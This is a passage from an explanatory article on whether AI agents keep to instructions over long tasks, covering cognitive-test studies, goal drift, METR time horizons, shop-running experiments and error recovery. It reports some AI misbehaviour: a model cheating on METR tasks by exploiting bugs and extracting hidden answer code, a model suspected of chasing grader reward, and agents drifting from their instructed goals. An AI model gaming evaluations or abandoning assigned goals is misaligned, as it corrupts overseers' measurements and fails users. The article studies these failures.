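This average counts every model equally, and 45 of the 54 had fewer than 27 billion parameters. In the nine larger models, a mismatch raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points, compared with 5 for people, but only three of the nine showed more interference than people did. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, and the researchers' plausible range runs from less than half the human level of interference to nearly four times that level. Across all 54 models, they found no reliable relation between size and interference. Larger models probably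 do better, but this study doesn't establish that. It also included no closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude, and no people took the text version, which may be easier or harder than naming ink colours.

The nine larger models did even better on the go/no-go test. In this test, a person presses a key when a particular colour appears and does nothing when any other colour does. People pressed on 21% of the trials that called for restraint, and none of the nine models ever did. But the test is hard for people partly because they have to respond quickly. The text version has no time limit, and the model only has to choose between the words PRESS and WITHHOLD. Little in these conditions pushes a model towards pressing, so a perfect score is weak evidence of inhibition.

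An earlier study, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), found that size didn't protect models from distraction. It used the flanker test, in which people respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore its neighbours. X and C call for one response, and B and V for the other, so in BBCBB the neighbours call for the wrong response. The study tested six open models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on 32 strings and 30 versions of the prompt. All six were nearly perfect when the neighbours called for the same response as the middle letter. When the neighbours called for the other response, the models' accuracy was around 40% to 60%, compared with 93% to 96% for people.

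With only two possible responses, guessing would have scored 50%. De Langis and colleagues point out that the models may have had trouble with the idea of a centre, and strings of up to 11 letters would make it harder to find. A model that can't find the middle letter would still do well when the surrounding letters call for the same response, because any letter then gives the right answer. The flanker scores therefore can't be used to tell distraction from bad counting.

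*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026), the final version of this study, contrasts the models' failures with their excellent recall. The models could repeat 50 digits in order, while people typically manage about seven. Forgetting the instruction is therefore unlikely to explain why they failed on a single short string.

The researchers also tested whether models could keep to a rule they had to work out for themselves. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a player sorts cards by colour, shape or number, learns only whether each choice was correct, and has to notice when the rule changes without warning. Healthy adults choose correctly about 77% of the time. The same six models scored between 12% and 32% with instructions based on those given to people. The best score rose to 52% when the prompt explicitly told models to keep a rule that had just worked and drop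 one that hadn't.

Some models seemed to find a rule and then lose it, since their accuracy rose slightly after a change and then fell sharply. That would be a failure to maintain a goal. But the two versions of the study report different kinds of errors. In the 2025 version, 31% to 50% of the models' answers followed the previous rule, as if from habit. In the 2026 version, with the basic prompt, only 2% to 9% did, and most errors followed no recent rule. An error pattern that changes this much between two versions of one test is hard to treat as a stable weakness of the models.

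Interference can also occur when a model answers correctly. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) measured it by giving familiar words temporary meanings. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" in a glossary entry, then asks for a word related to "doctor". Under the glossary, the correct answer is "forest", but the ordinary meaning of "doctor" suggests "hospital". A control prompt gives the same definition to a word with weaker associations, such as "class". Wang compared how strongly the model preferred "forest" to "hospital" under each prompt.

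In one small model, Google's Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, "forest" was about 19 million times as probable as "hospital" when the glossary redefined "class", but only about 3,000 times as probable when it redefined "doctor". The model favoured the correct word, "forest", in both cases, so scoring only its answers would not have revealed the interference. Wang found some interference, on average, in all 11 models tested, none of which had more than nine billion parameters. It was smaller in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. Except when the redefinitions swapped opposites, such as "small" for "big", interference was greater when the model ordinarily had a stronger preference for the familiar word, as would be expected if a habit is competing with the instruction.

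Wang also examined the internal activity of five of the smallest models to see how they could recover the lost preference, using only the redefinitions that swapped opposites. Copying this activity from the control prompt into the conflicting one restored nearly all of the preference, but it had to be copied at three places: the word being defined, its new meaning, and the later question. When the activity for the new meaning came from an unrelated example, the familiar answer still became less likely, but the correct answer also lost much of its support. The model therefore had to retain what the instruction said as well as suppress the habit.

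### Does running code count as passing?

TechRadar reports that GPT-5, in its "Thinking" mode, can write and run a program that completes the Stroop test flawlessly. Such a program can presumably measure the colour of the pixels, so the word's meaning doesn't matter. Patel told Dolan that models that run code tend to solve the test perfectly, but he thinks this defeats its purpose, which is to find out whether someone can suppress the urge to read. He points out that people can also cheat by blurring their vision until the words are illegible.

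One reply is that a user who needs 40 colours named correctly has no reason to mind how the system does it. A ruler gives the right length of a line even while an optical illusion makes the line look longer. The disagreement is again about whether to test the model or the whole system.

Even for users, though, running code only partly solves the problem. Patel says a few of the models used code only some of the time, so a user couldn't count on it. Code also helps only when a program can take over the part of the task that causes the conflict. In the translation example, a program could swap each product name for a placeholder before the translation and put it back afterwards. It would be much harder to write one that enforces an instruction such as "be friendly, but don't promise anything".

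Patel also objects to letting a model reason in writing before it answers. This is a stricter position, because a model that reasons about BBCBB still has the four Bs in its context and still has to answer according to the C. De Langis and colleagues at first left out reasoning models, arguing that the original experiments prevent deliberate thought by making people respond quickly. When they included reasoning models in the 2026 version, accuracy on conflicting strings rose from 47.1% to 91.0% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 63.8% to 98.5% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

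Excluding reasoning makes sense for testing whether a model's first response resists distraction, but less sense for testing whether an agent will follow its instructions, because agents can usually reason before they act. A better objection to allowing reasoning is that the models needed so much of it. They wrote several hundred tokens or more about a string that people deal with in under half a second, and they wrote just as much when all the letters agreed, so they weren't matching their effort to the difficulty. An agent that reasoned this long at every step would be slow and expensive, and one that did so only occasionally would have to recognise when it was necessary.

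Reasoning helped far less with card sorting. A Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters reached 53% at best, and some runs hit a 30,000-token limit before finishing. The prompt told the model to keep any rule that worked, but in one case its reasoning led it away from that instruction. It noted that sorting by number had just been correct and then wrote, "But maybe the rule changed?"

It is hard to say what result would change Patel's mind. He told Dolan that his team doesn't claim language models can't do the Stroop task, and that models could probably handle longer lists with more training data. But he would regard that as a skill learned through heavy exposure to one task, not as general control. On that view, a future model could name 40 colours without code or reasoning and still not have shown executive control. A fairer test would use many kinds of conflict that no developer has trained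 for, so that a model couldn't pass by learning just one.

Patel also says that few tasks involve a habit as strong as reading. If so, a model could fail the Stroop test badly and still follow most instructions at work, where the habits it has to resist are usually weaker.

### Clutter, second tasks and scrambled order

More often, an agent has to pick out what it needs from a context full of other material. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) tested how much this matters by keeping a problem the same and changing only how the prompt presented it. The problems were arithmetic word problems, chains of facts in which one thing turns into another, and analogies in which the model has to infer a rule from examples. Each prompt contained several problems of one type, then repeated one of the questions and told the model to answer only that one. The paper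 tested five open models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters.

Adding more irrelevant problems, at least in moderate numbers, did little to reduce performance on word problems and chains of facts. Performance on analogies fell much sooner, because each extra set of examples introduced another possible rule. A word problem on the same topic that called for a different operation was more distracting than an unrelated one, and similar distractors had an even larger effect on analogies. Similar distractors didn't reduce performance on chains of facts, because the names in the question showed which chain to follow. This suggests that an agent may be misled more easily by an outdated version of its own plan than by a much longer document about something else.

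The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers added a second task or made the problem harder to follow. Before these changes, the models solved 88% to 90% of the word problems, 91% to 98% of the chains and 45% to 50% of the analogies.

| Change to the prompt | Word problems | Chains of facts | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also remember a sequence of three words | +0.2 | −1.3 | −6.5 |
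| Also count keywords | −6.1 | −2.4 | −4.2 |
| Also do some arithmetic | −3.2 | −2.9 | −6.4 |
| Shuffle the steps within each problem | −13.2 | −2.5 | −20.7 |
| Shuffle the steps across problems | −34.4 | −14.2 | −31.2 |
| Leave one detail for the model to infer | −7.9 | −36.9 | −11.3 |

Adding a second task never lowered scores by more than 6.5 points, so these models could usually do two small things at once. Scrambling the order lowered scores far more, even though the prompt still contained every fact needed for the answer. When the researchers shuffled steps across problems, a model had to work out which statements belonged together before it could start on the answer. It could fail at this while following its instructions as well as it was able to. Some of what looks like distraction in a long, messy context may therefore be difficulty piecing the information together. People also do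 worse when material is badly organised, so the decline doesn't by itself show that models lack a kind of control that people have.

Gupta and colleagues tried to reduce the effect by training a small network to recognise badly presented prompts from a model's internal activity, then nudging that activity towards the pattern for clearer prompts. This raised scores on two sets of questions about long documents by an average of only 0.42 points. Tidying the prompt may well achieve more, since models scored 34 points higher on word problems when the steps were in order than when they were scattered among other problems. Agents working on several jobs at once often face scattered prompts, because results arrive in whatever order the work finishes. The much larger models behind commercial agents may cope with this better than the five tested here.

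## Staying on task for hours and days

Companies want agents that can work for hours or days, but even an agent that rarely slips is likely to slip somewhere in a job that long. If it gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent and it never fixes them, its chance of getting n steps right in a row is pⁿ. That chance falls to 50% when

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

For the length at which the chance is still 80%, replace 0.5 with 0.8.

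| Chance of getting each step right | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this arithmetic. In a 2023 slide deck, the computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions and declared that models that write one token at a time are "doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that small gains compound too. If a model's accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, its score on a test of single steps hardly changes, but it can do ten times as many steps in a row.

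Both conclusions depend on the assumptions. An agent gets about twice as far as the table shows if it finds and repairs half its errors, and less far if its error rate rises during the job.

### Following a plan without losing count

A long job can fail because the agent made a bad plan or because it carried out a good plan badly. To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn gave the model one word, and it had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. If "apple" was worth 12 and "chair" −7, the correct replies to "apple", "chair", "apple" would be 12, 5 and 17.

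The main experiment tested open Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be above 4% per turn to produce that result, far higher than its first-turn accuracy suggests.

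The models could do either half of the task alone, looking up numbers or adding pairs of them, almost perfectly for many turns. They slowly got worse at keeping a running total when the prompt gave them the numbers, and got worse much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. So the main difficulty was keeping track of the total while doing something else.

The error rate might have risen because the context was getting longer or because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with correct ones, or with a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the previous answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, so length alone did some harm. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

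Larger models coped better with length but not with their own mistakes. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but still got worse as the researchers added errors to it. This may be because developers first train models to continue text plausibly, and the most plausible continuation of a long list of wrong sums is another wrong sum. The same tendency helps models imitate a few correct examples in a prompt.

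Letting the models reason first made a large difference. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The experiment doesn't show why. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to pursue the right answer instead of a plausible continuation, or they may have approached each turn afresh because the record left out their earlier reasoning.

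Telling a model to check its work was less effective. The Gemma3 models did better at first when prompted to verify the previous total, but the checking filled their context windows sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, because the latest total contains everything it needs from earlier turns. In some other tasks, the model would lose information it still needs, such as an instruction at the start of a long translation to leave product names in English.

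The researchers also asked newer models to add up a whole list in one turn, with reasoning allowed, and measured the longest list each model got right at least 80% of the time. This was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent and went uncorrected, GPT-5 would be making about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude about one in 2,000. Few single-step tests would detect that difference, even though it makes GPT-5's list five times as long as Claude's.

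To see whether self-conditioning matters in more realistic work than adding numbers, Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA, which sets research questions, 33% on WebShop, which simulates online shopping, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household chores. These figures are much weaker evidence than the experiment. An agent that keeps repeating a failed search may be imitating its own mistakes or may have no better idea, and researchers could tell which only by rewriting its history.

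### Losing the goal in a long history

A web-browsing study from December 2025, *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, came closer to that experiment. It gave agents using Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1, Llama 4 and o4-mini jobs whose later parts depended on information from earlier parts, then inserted records of unrelated browsing in between. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of agent failures, reports that success fell from 40–50% with a short history to below 10% with a long one, even when the relevant information was still inside the context window. The agents mostly failed by losing track of the original objective or getting stuck in loops.

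This is a large drop, but it is specific to one kind of length. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the amount of text a model can take in at once, and both from whether a system retains information between steps or sessions. The web study mainly lengthened the text, by adding records of other jobs. An agent that spends a day on one job also builds up a long history, but most of it concerns that job and may help the agent keep track of the goal. The result is more worrying for a personal assistant that handles dozens of errands in the same conversation.

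A long history can hurt an agent's performance even when all of it concerns a single job. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of coding agents in which performance fell faster and faster as conversations grew. The agents reread files they had already processed, repeated tool calls that had failed, and wrote redundant summaries that left even less room for useful information.

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, published by Rauno Arike and colleagues in May 2025, tested agents that, unlike those in the studies above, had a reason to abandon their goal. They traded simulated stocks with a goal from their instructions, while the environment pushed them towards a competing one. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra support from its harness, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Every model drifted to some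 extent, though, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the context. This looks a lot like self-conditioning, except that the agents repeated habits rather than arithmetic errors.

*Inherited Goal Drift*, a 2026 follow-up, used the same trading environment and found that newer models mostly resisted the pressure. But many of them drifted too when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. So a model that keeps to its own goal well may still continue another agent's mistake, which matters when agents hand unfinished work to each other.

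Complaints about drift have continued with newer models. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that mission creep was common in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. He suspects the model pursues whatever an AI grader would reward, which may not be what the user wanted. This is an impression rather than a test result. His explanation differs from forgetting, because an agent that expands a job to earn credit may still remember the original instruction.

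### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has produced the best-known measurements of how long a task agents can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them and records how long they take. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed, and the point where the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

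A two-hour horizon measures task difficulty by how long a person would take, not by how long an agent can work before it loses track of the task. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR also doesn't count work as a long task just because there is a lot of it. It would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could do them separately. By that standard, Sinha and colleagues' running total isn't really a long task either, since several people could each add up part of the list. For METR, a long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

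Horizons have risen quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original study, estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-5 (August 2025) reached about 2 hours 17 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) reached 4 hours 49 minutes. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks. Its new estimates for 14 models differed somewhat from the old ones but were generally within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026). In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours".

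METR couldn't give a more exact figure because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires enough tasks on which the model often fails. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on how the curve is extended beyond the data.

The rise is evidence that agents have become better at sustained work, but it doesn't measure that improvement alone. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) remarked that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the knowledge or skill for single steps. It credited the increase mainly to agents becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, but also to better reasoning and tool use. A task that takes a person eight hours usually contains harder steps than one that takes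 ten minutes, so a model can fail it without losing focus.

### Is the risk of failure constant?

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these results in which each minute of a task, measured in human working time, carries the same risk of failure. Under this model, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is the pⁿ calculation with minutes in place of steps.

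The model predicts that the 80% horizon will always be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, that would be 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

Surprisingly, Claude failed more often on short tasks and less often on long ones than Ord's model predicts. If agents became more error-prone as they went on, as self-conditioning suggests, they would be relatively reliable on short tasks and the 80% horizon would be more than 32% of the 50% horizon, but it was only 9%.

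An agent's risk of failure can be constant within every task and still appear to fall over time across a whole set of tasks, because tasks that take people equally long may differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. Suppose an agent faces a constant risk in every task, but its chance of success halves every 16 hours in the half of tasks that suit it well and every hour in the half that suit it badly. Its 50% horizon across all tasks would be about three hours, from which Ord's ratio would predict an 80% horizon of 58 minutes. The true figure would be about 40 minutes, because the badly suited tasks cause many early failures, while the well suited ones keep the average success rate up at longer durations.

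METR's results suggest that GPT-5's risk of failure varies widely between tasks of similar length. In six attempts at each task that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If these tasks had all carried the same moderate risk of failure, nearly all of them would have had mixed results.

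Some of the gap may have other causes. An agent might face most of its risk of failure at the start, for example by misreading the instructions, and be fairly safe once it has understood them. The 80% horizon also depends on the shape of the curve that METR chose to fit. The gap may also vary between models. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, METR's chart put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours. Its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, so its ratio is at most about 25%, which is closer to Ord's prediction but still below it.

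So a short 80% horizon is poor evidence of a short attention span. Claude Opus 4.5's was 27 minutes, probably because it couldn't do some fairly short tasks, even though it could do some much longer ones reliably. Someone who wants to give it a five-hour job would learn more from its record on similar jobs than from either horizon.

### When a score depends on cheating

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task didn't allow, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon depended on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

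| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three values robust. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, while counting it as failure may understate what the model could have done honestly. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

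A model that finds the answer in a hidden file skips most of the long task, so however the run is scored, it provides no evidence about whether the model could have kept going.

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the researchers added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, and found that the exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.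 Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree about the trend.

The models did worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, they had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Neither result looks like a failure to stay on task, since a model could stay focused on designing a test for a week and still produce one that nobody wants to use.

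### From test tasks to real projects

METR's main tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. Most jobs are messier, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Agents also did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. METR's human times come from professionals who know their field but not the particular project, so they resemble a new freelancer more than an employee who wrote the code.

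Naam argues that these differences make METR's chart badly misleading about real work. OpenAI and Google have both published data on how often their agents succeed at tasks inside the company. He reads this data as showing that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's data would give roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

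Naam already raised his figure for OpenAI in the agents' favour, to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. He also considers that an expert on the project might work up to ten times as fast as METR's professionals, which would narrow the gap but not close it. But his comparison uses the 80% threshold, and Claude Opus 4.5's results show how far a mix of easy and hard tasks can lower the time horizon at that threshold, so agents with a 16-minute horizon at 80% may still complete many tasks that take hours.

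Agents also seem unlikely to fail such short tasks because they lose focus over time. An agent that fails a 15-minute task more probably misunderstood the request or lacked knowledge that everyone in the office takes for granted. Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that an agent could do an employee's job unaided, but weaker evidence about how long it can stay on task.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people had intervened in more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. A success rate that counts these tasks therefore includes work the agents did with help. Some interventions may have rescued the task, for example by stopping an agent from pursuing the wrong goal, while others may only have added a request, such as a different chart format. To show how well the agents stay on task, OpenAI would have to separate these kinds of intervention and report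 how many tasks would have failed without help.

Agents have also finished large projects. In July 2026, AI agents working under one engineer ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. Agents that regularly forgot their goal could hardly have completed that much connected work. But a port suits agents unusually well, because the existing program defines what the new one must do, and comparing the two can reveal a mistake soon after an agent makes it. The engineer could also step in, and the 11 days don't show how long any single agent worked alone.

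Research lacks a finished version to copy. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested on one of the papers, produced similar results. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge harshly when someone else answers their question. Still, the agents evidently could keep working through a long technical job, but they seem to have lacked judgement about which results would be worth having.

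### Running a shop

Running a shop has no final answer. The manager has to keep making sensible decisions for as long as the shop stays open, and a mistake loses money but doesn't end the run. The pⁿ arithmetic therefore doesn't apply directly, because one bad order among a thousand good ones hardly matters unless the manager repeats it.

In spring 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers worked for Anthropic and so qualified for the staff discount, Claude announced that it would abolish discount codes,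 but it was offering them again within days.

That episode shows that deciding on a policy is different from keeping to it. Claude could see that the discounts made no sense once somebody raised the matter. But its decision didn't last, either because it had dropped out of the context or because each new customer's request outweighed it. Developers could fix the first problem with a written record of past decisions. To fix the second, Claude would also have to follow that record when a customer asked politely for an exception.

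In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase in which Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, ran the shop. The shop had better tools for tracking stock and customers, stricter procedures for checking prices, and another agent as its chief executive. It now rarely had a loss-making week. But the models and the harness had both changed, so either could account for the improvement.

Andon Labs also built a simulated version that gives every model the same shop. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published the first edition, Vending-Bench, in February 2025. An agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee, and has to order stock, set prices and empty the cash from a vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average net worth of about $2,200, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried it. But its results varied widely, and in its worst run it ended with less than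 it started with.

Every model had some runs that broke down, typically after a small mistake. The agent assumed that an order had arrived when it hadn't, failed to stock the machine, and then spent the rest of the run on some irrelevant response to the problem. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up, so forgetting was probably not the main cause. The breakdowns are better described as the result of a single mistake that shaped everything after it.

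The successor, Vending-Bench 2, runs for a simulated year and adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers. Gemini 3 Pro ended with an average of about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Both made a steady profit over the year, so models have evidently become much better at keeping a business going. But Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. An agent can stay on task all year and still miss most of the profit because it negotiates badly or stocks the wrong products.

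## Recovering from errors and unexpected failures

In Vending-Bench, wrongly thinking that an order had arrived could derail the rest of an agent's run. A human shopkeeper who made the same mistake would find the shelf empty, ring the supplier and carry on.

To recover, an agent has to notice the problem, find its cause, choose a remedy, undo any damage and resume the task. Suppose an agent is refunding 200 customers, and at customer 120 the payment tool times out, meaning it doesn't answer within the time allowed. The agent can easily notice the problem because it gets an error message, but the cause is less obvious. Either the request never reached the payment company, or the refund went through and only the confirmation got lost. The agent should therefore check the customer's account before trying again. If it just repeats the request, it may pay the customer twice and then have to cancel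 the second payment or ask for the money back. Once customer 120 has the correct refund, the agent should continue with customer 121 rather than start over.

In this example a tool failed, but the agent could also make a mistake, such as typing £500 instead of £50. That would be harder to notice, because the payment tool would process either amount without an error. Circumstances could also change, for instance if the company lowered its refund limit that afternoon. The agent would notice the refusals, but it might suspect a typing mistake, since the same request had worked all morning.

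### How repair lengthens a job

The pⁿ arithmetic assumes that an agent never fixes its errors. If it instead repairs a share r of them, the rate of unrepaired errors per step is (1 − p)(1 − r). The number of steps it can complete half the time is then

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))

| Share of errors repaired | Steps at 50% success, if p = 99% |
|---|---|
| None | 69 |
| 50% | 138 |
| 90% | 693 |
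| 95% | 1,386 |
| 99% | 6,931 |

Repairing 90% of errors helps as much as making 90% fewer. But a repair succeeds only if all five parts of the recovery succeed. An agent that managed each part 90% of the time would repair only 59% of its errors (0.9⁵) and would reach 169 steps.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally easy to repair, and that repairs take no time and cause no new errors. Ignoring repair time usually matters least. The agent makes about seven errors over 693 steps, and if each takes five extra steps to fix, the job becomes only 5% longer.

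Irreversible actions matter much more. If 5% of an agent's errors are irreversible, such as deleting a file that has no backup, it can't get beyond 1,386 steps, however good it is at repairing the rest. Undetected errors also limit an agent. If it overlooks 40% of its errors, it can repair at most 60%, which limits it to 173 steps. If unrepaired errors lead to more errors through self-conditioning, the agent will do worse than the formula predicts.

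Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) reports how often AI models repaired their errors in coding tasks. The company, which supplies data to AI developers, used a language model to label about 4,000 errors in 1,805 attempts at 99 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 made 2.09 errors per task and repaired 87.0% of them. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, a much smaller model, made 2.97 and repaired 70.2%. Nemotron made about 1.4 times as many errors as Claude but left more than three times as many unrepaired.

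Snorkel AI concludes that recovery separates success from failure, because agents repaired 95.0% of errors in the tasks they passed and 73.5% in those they failed. This is partly circular, since an unrepaired error is often the reason a task fails. Repair rates for each kind of error are more informative. Agents recovered from 85% of errors in typing or using commands but only 35% of network errors, so a single value of r hides a lot of variation. An agent can correct its own command but usually can't fix a network it doesn't control.

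METR credited the growth in time horizons partly to agents adapting better to their mistakes. Success rates alone can't confirm this, because agents could complete longer tasks either by making fewer errors or by recovering from more of them. Telling these apart requires reading the transcripts, which METR's original study did for a sample of failed runs. It attributed more than a third of GPT-4's failures to repeating an action that had already failed, but only two of 32 failures by OpenAI's later model o1. This supports METR's explanation for the early part of the trend, but doesn't show how much recovery has contributed to the growth since.

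### Can models correct their own reasoning?

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review their answers to reasoning problems without telling them whether the answers were right. The reviews didn't improve the scores and often lowered them, because the models replaced correct answers with wrong ones. In their 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues still cite this as evidence that self-correction is unreliable without outside feedback. But agents often get outside feedback, such as compiler errors, which can reveal mistakes they might miss when rereading their own work.

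Later tests found that models missed errors in their own output more often than the same errors in text from someone else. So they often had the knowledge to recognise an error but didn't apply it to their own work. This may be because most of the text they learn from is finished writing, with the mistakes already removed.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) found that models recovered more often from large errors than from small ones, and more often when the context gave them reason to expect an error. This suggests that a model would be more likely to catch a mistaken refund of £5,000 than one of £55.

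Reasoning models have more opportunities to correct themselves because they write at length before they answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tested several open models by interrupting their reasoning, altering it and letting them continue. Short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", were central to their recovery. But recovering could lengthen the reasoning by up to 250% in some settings. Paraphrasing a model's earlier reasoning also lowered its accuracy, even though this introduced no error.

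A model that makes an error may still be able to solve the problem. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that when researchers restarted failed reasoning from just before the first error, some of the new attempts reached the right answer. In other cases, the model kept failing however often it tried.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) focuses on the second kind of failure and describes a "no-recovery bottleneck". Pushkin and Abbé gave models the best strategy for a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n pieces have to swap places along a row, and asked for every move. With 13 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes 195 moves. Models generally did better when the harness asked for each move in a separate call and supplied only the current position, because earlier text could no longer mislead them. But a model that sees only the current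 position can't tell that it got there by mistake.

This matters more because the errors clustered on a few hard moves instead of being rare and scattered. With 12 or more pieces on each side, o4-mini got some moves wrong more than half the time, while making almost no errors on most of the others. Asking several times and taking the majority answer doesn't help with such moves. If a model gets a move right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the majority answer from five attempts will be right only 32% of the time, and adding more attempts will lower that further.

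Pushkin and Abbé helped the model get past many hard moves by asking it to plan eight moves ahead whenever its answers differed. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction later, which gives the model a chance to revise it. They also included plans that started one move earlier, so the model sometimes approached the hard move from an easier position. With these changes, o4-mini could solve puzzles with up to 13 pieces on each side, compared with 11 when it made each move in isolation.

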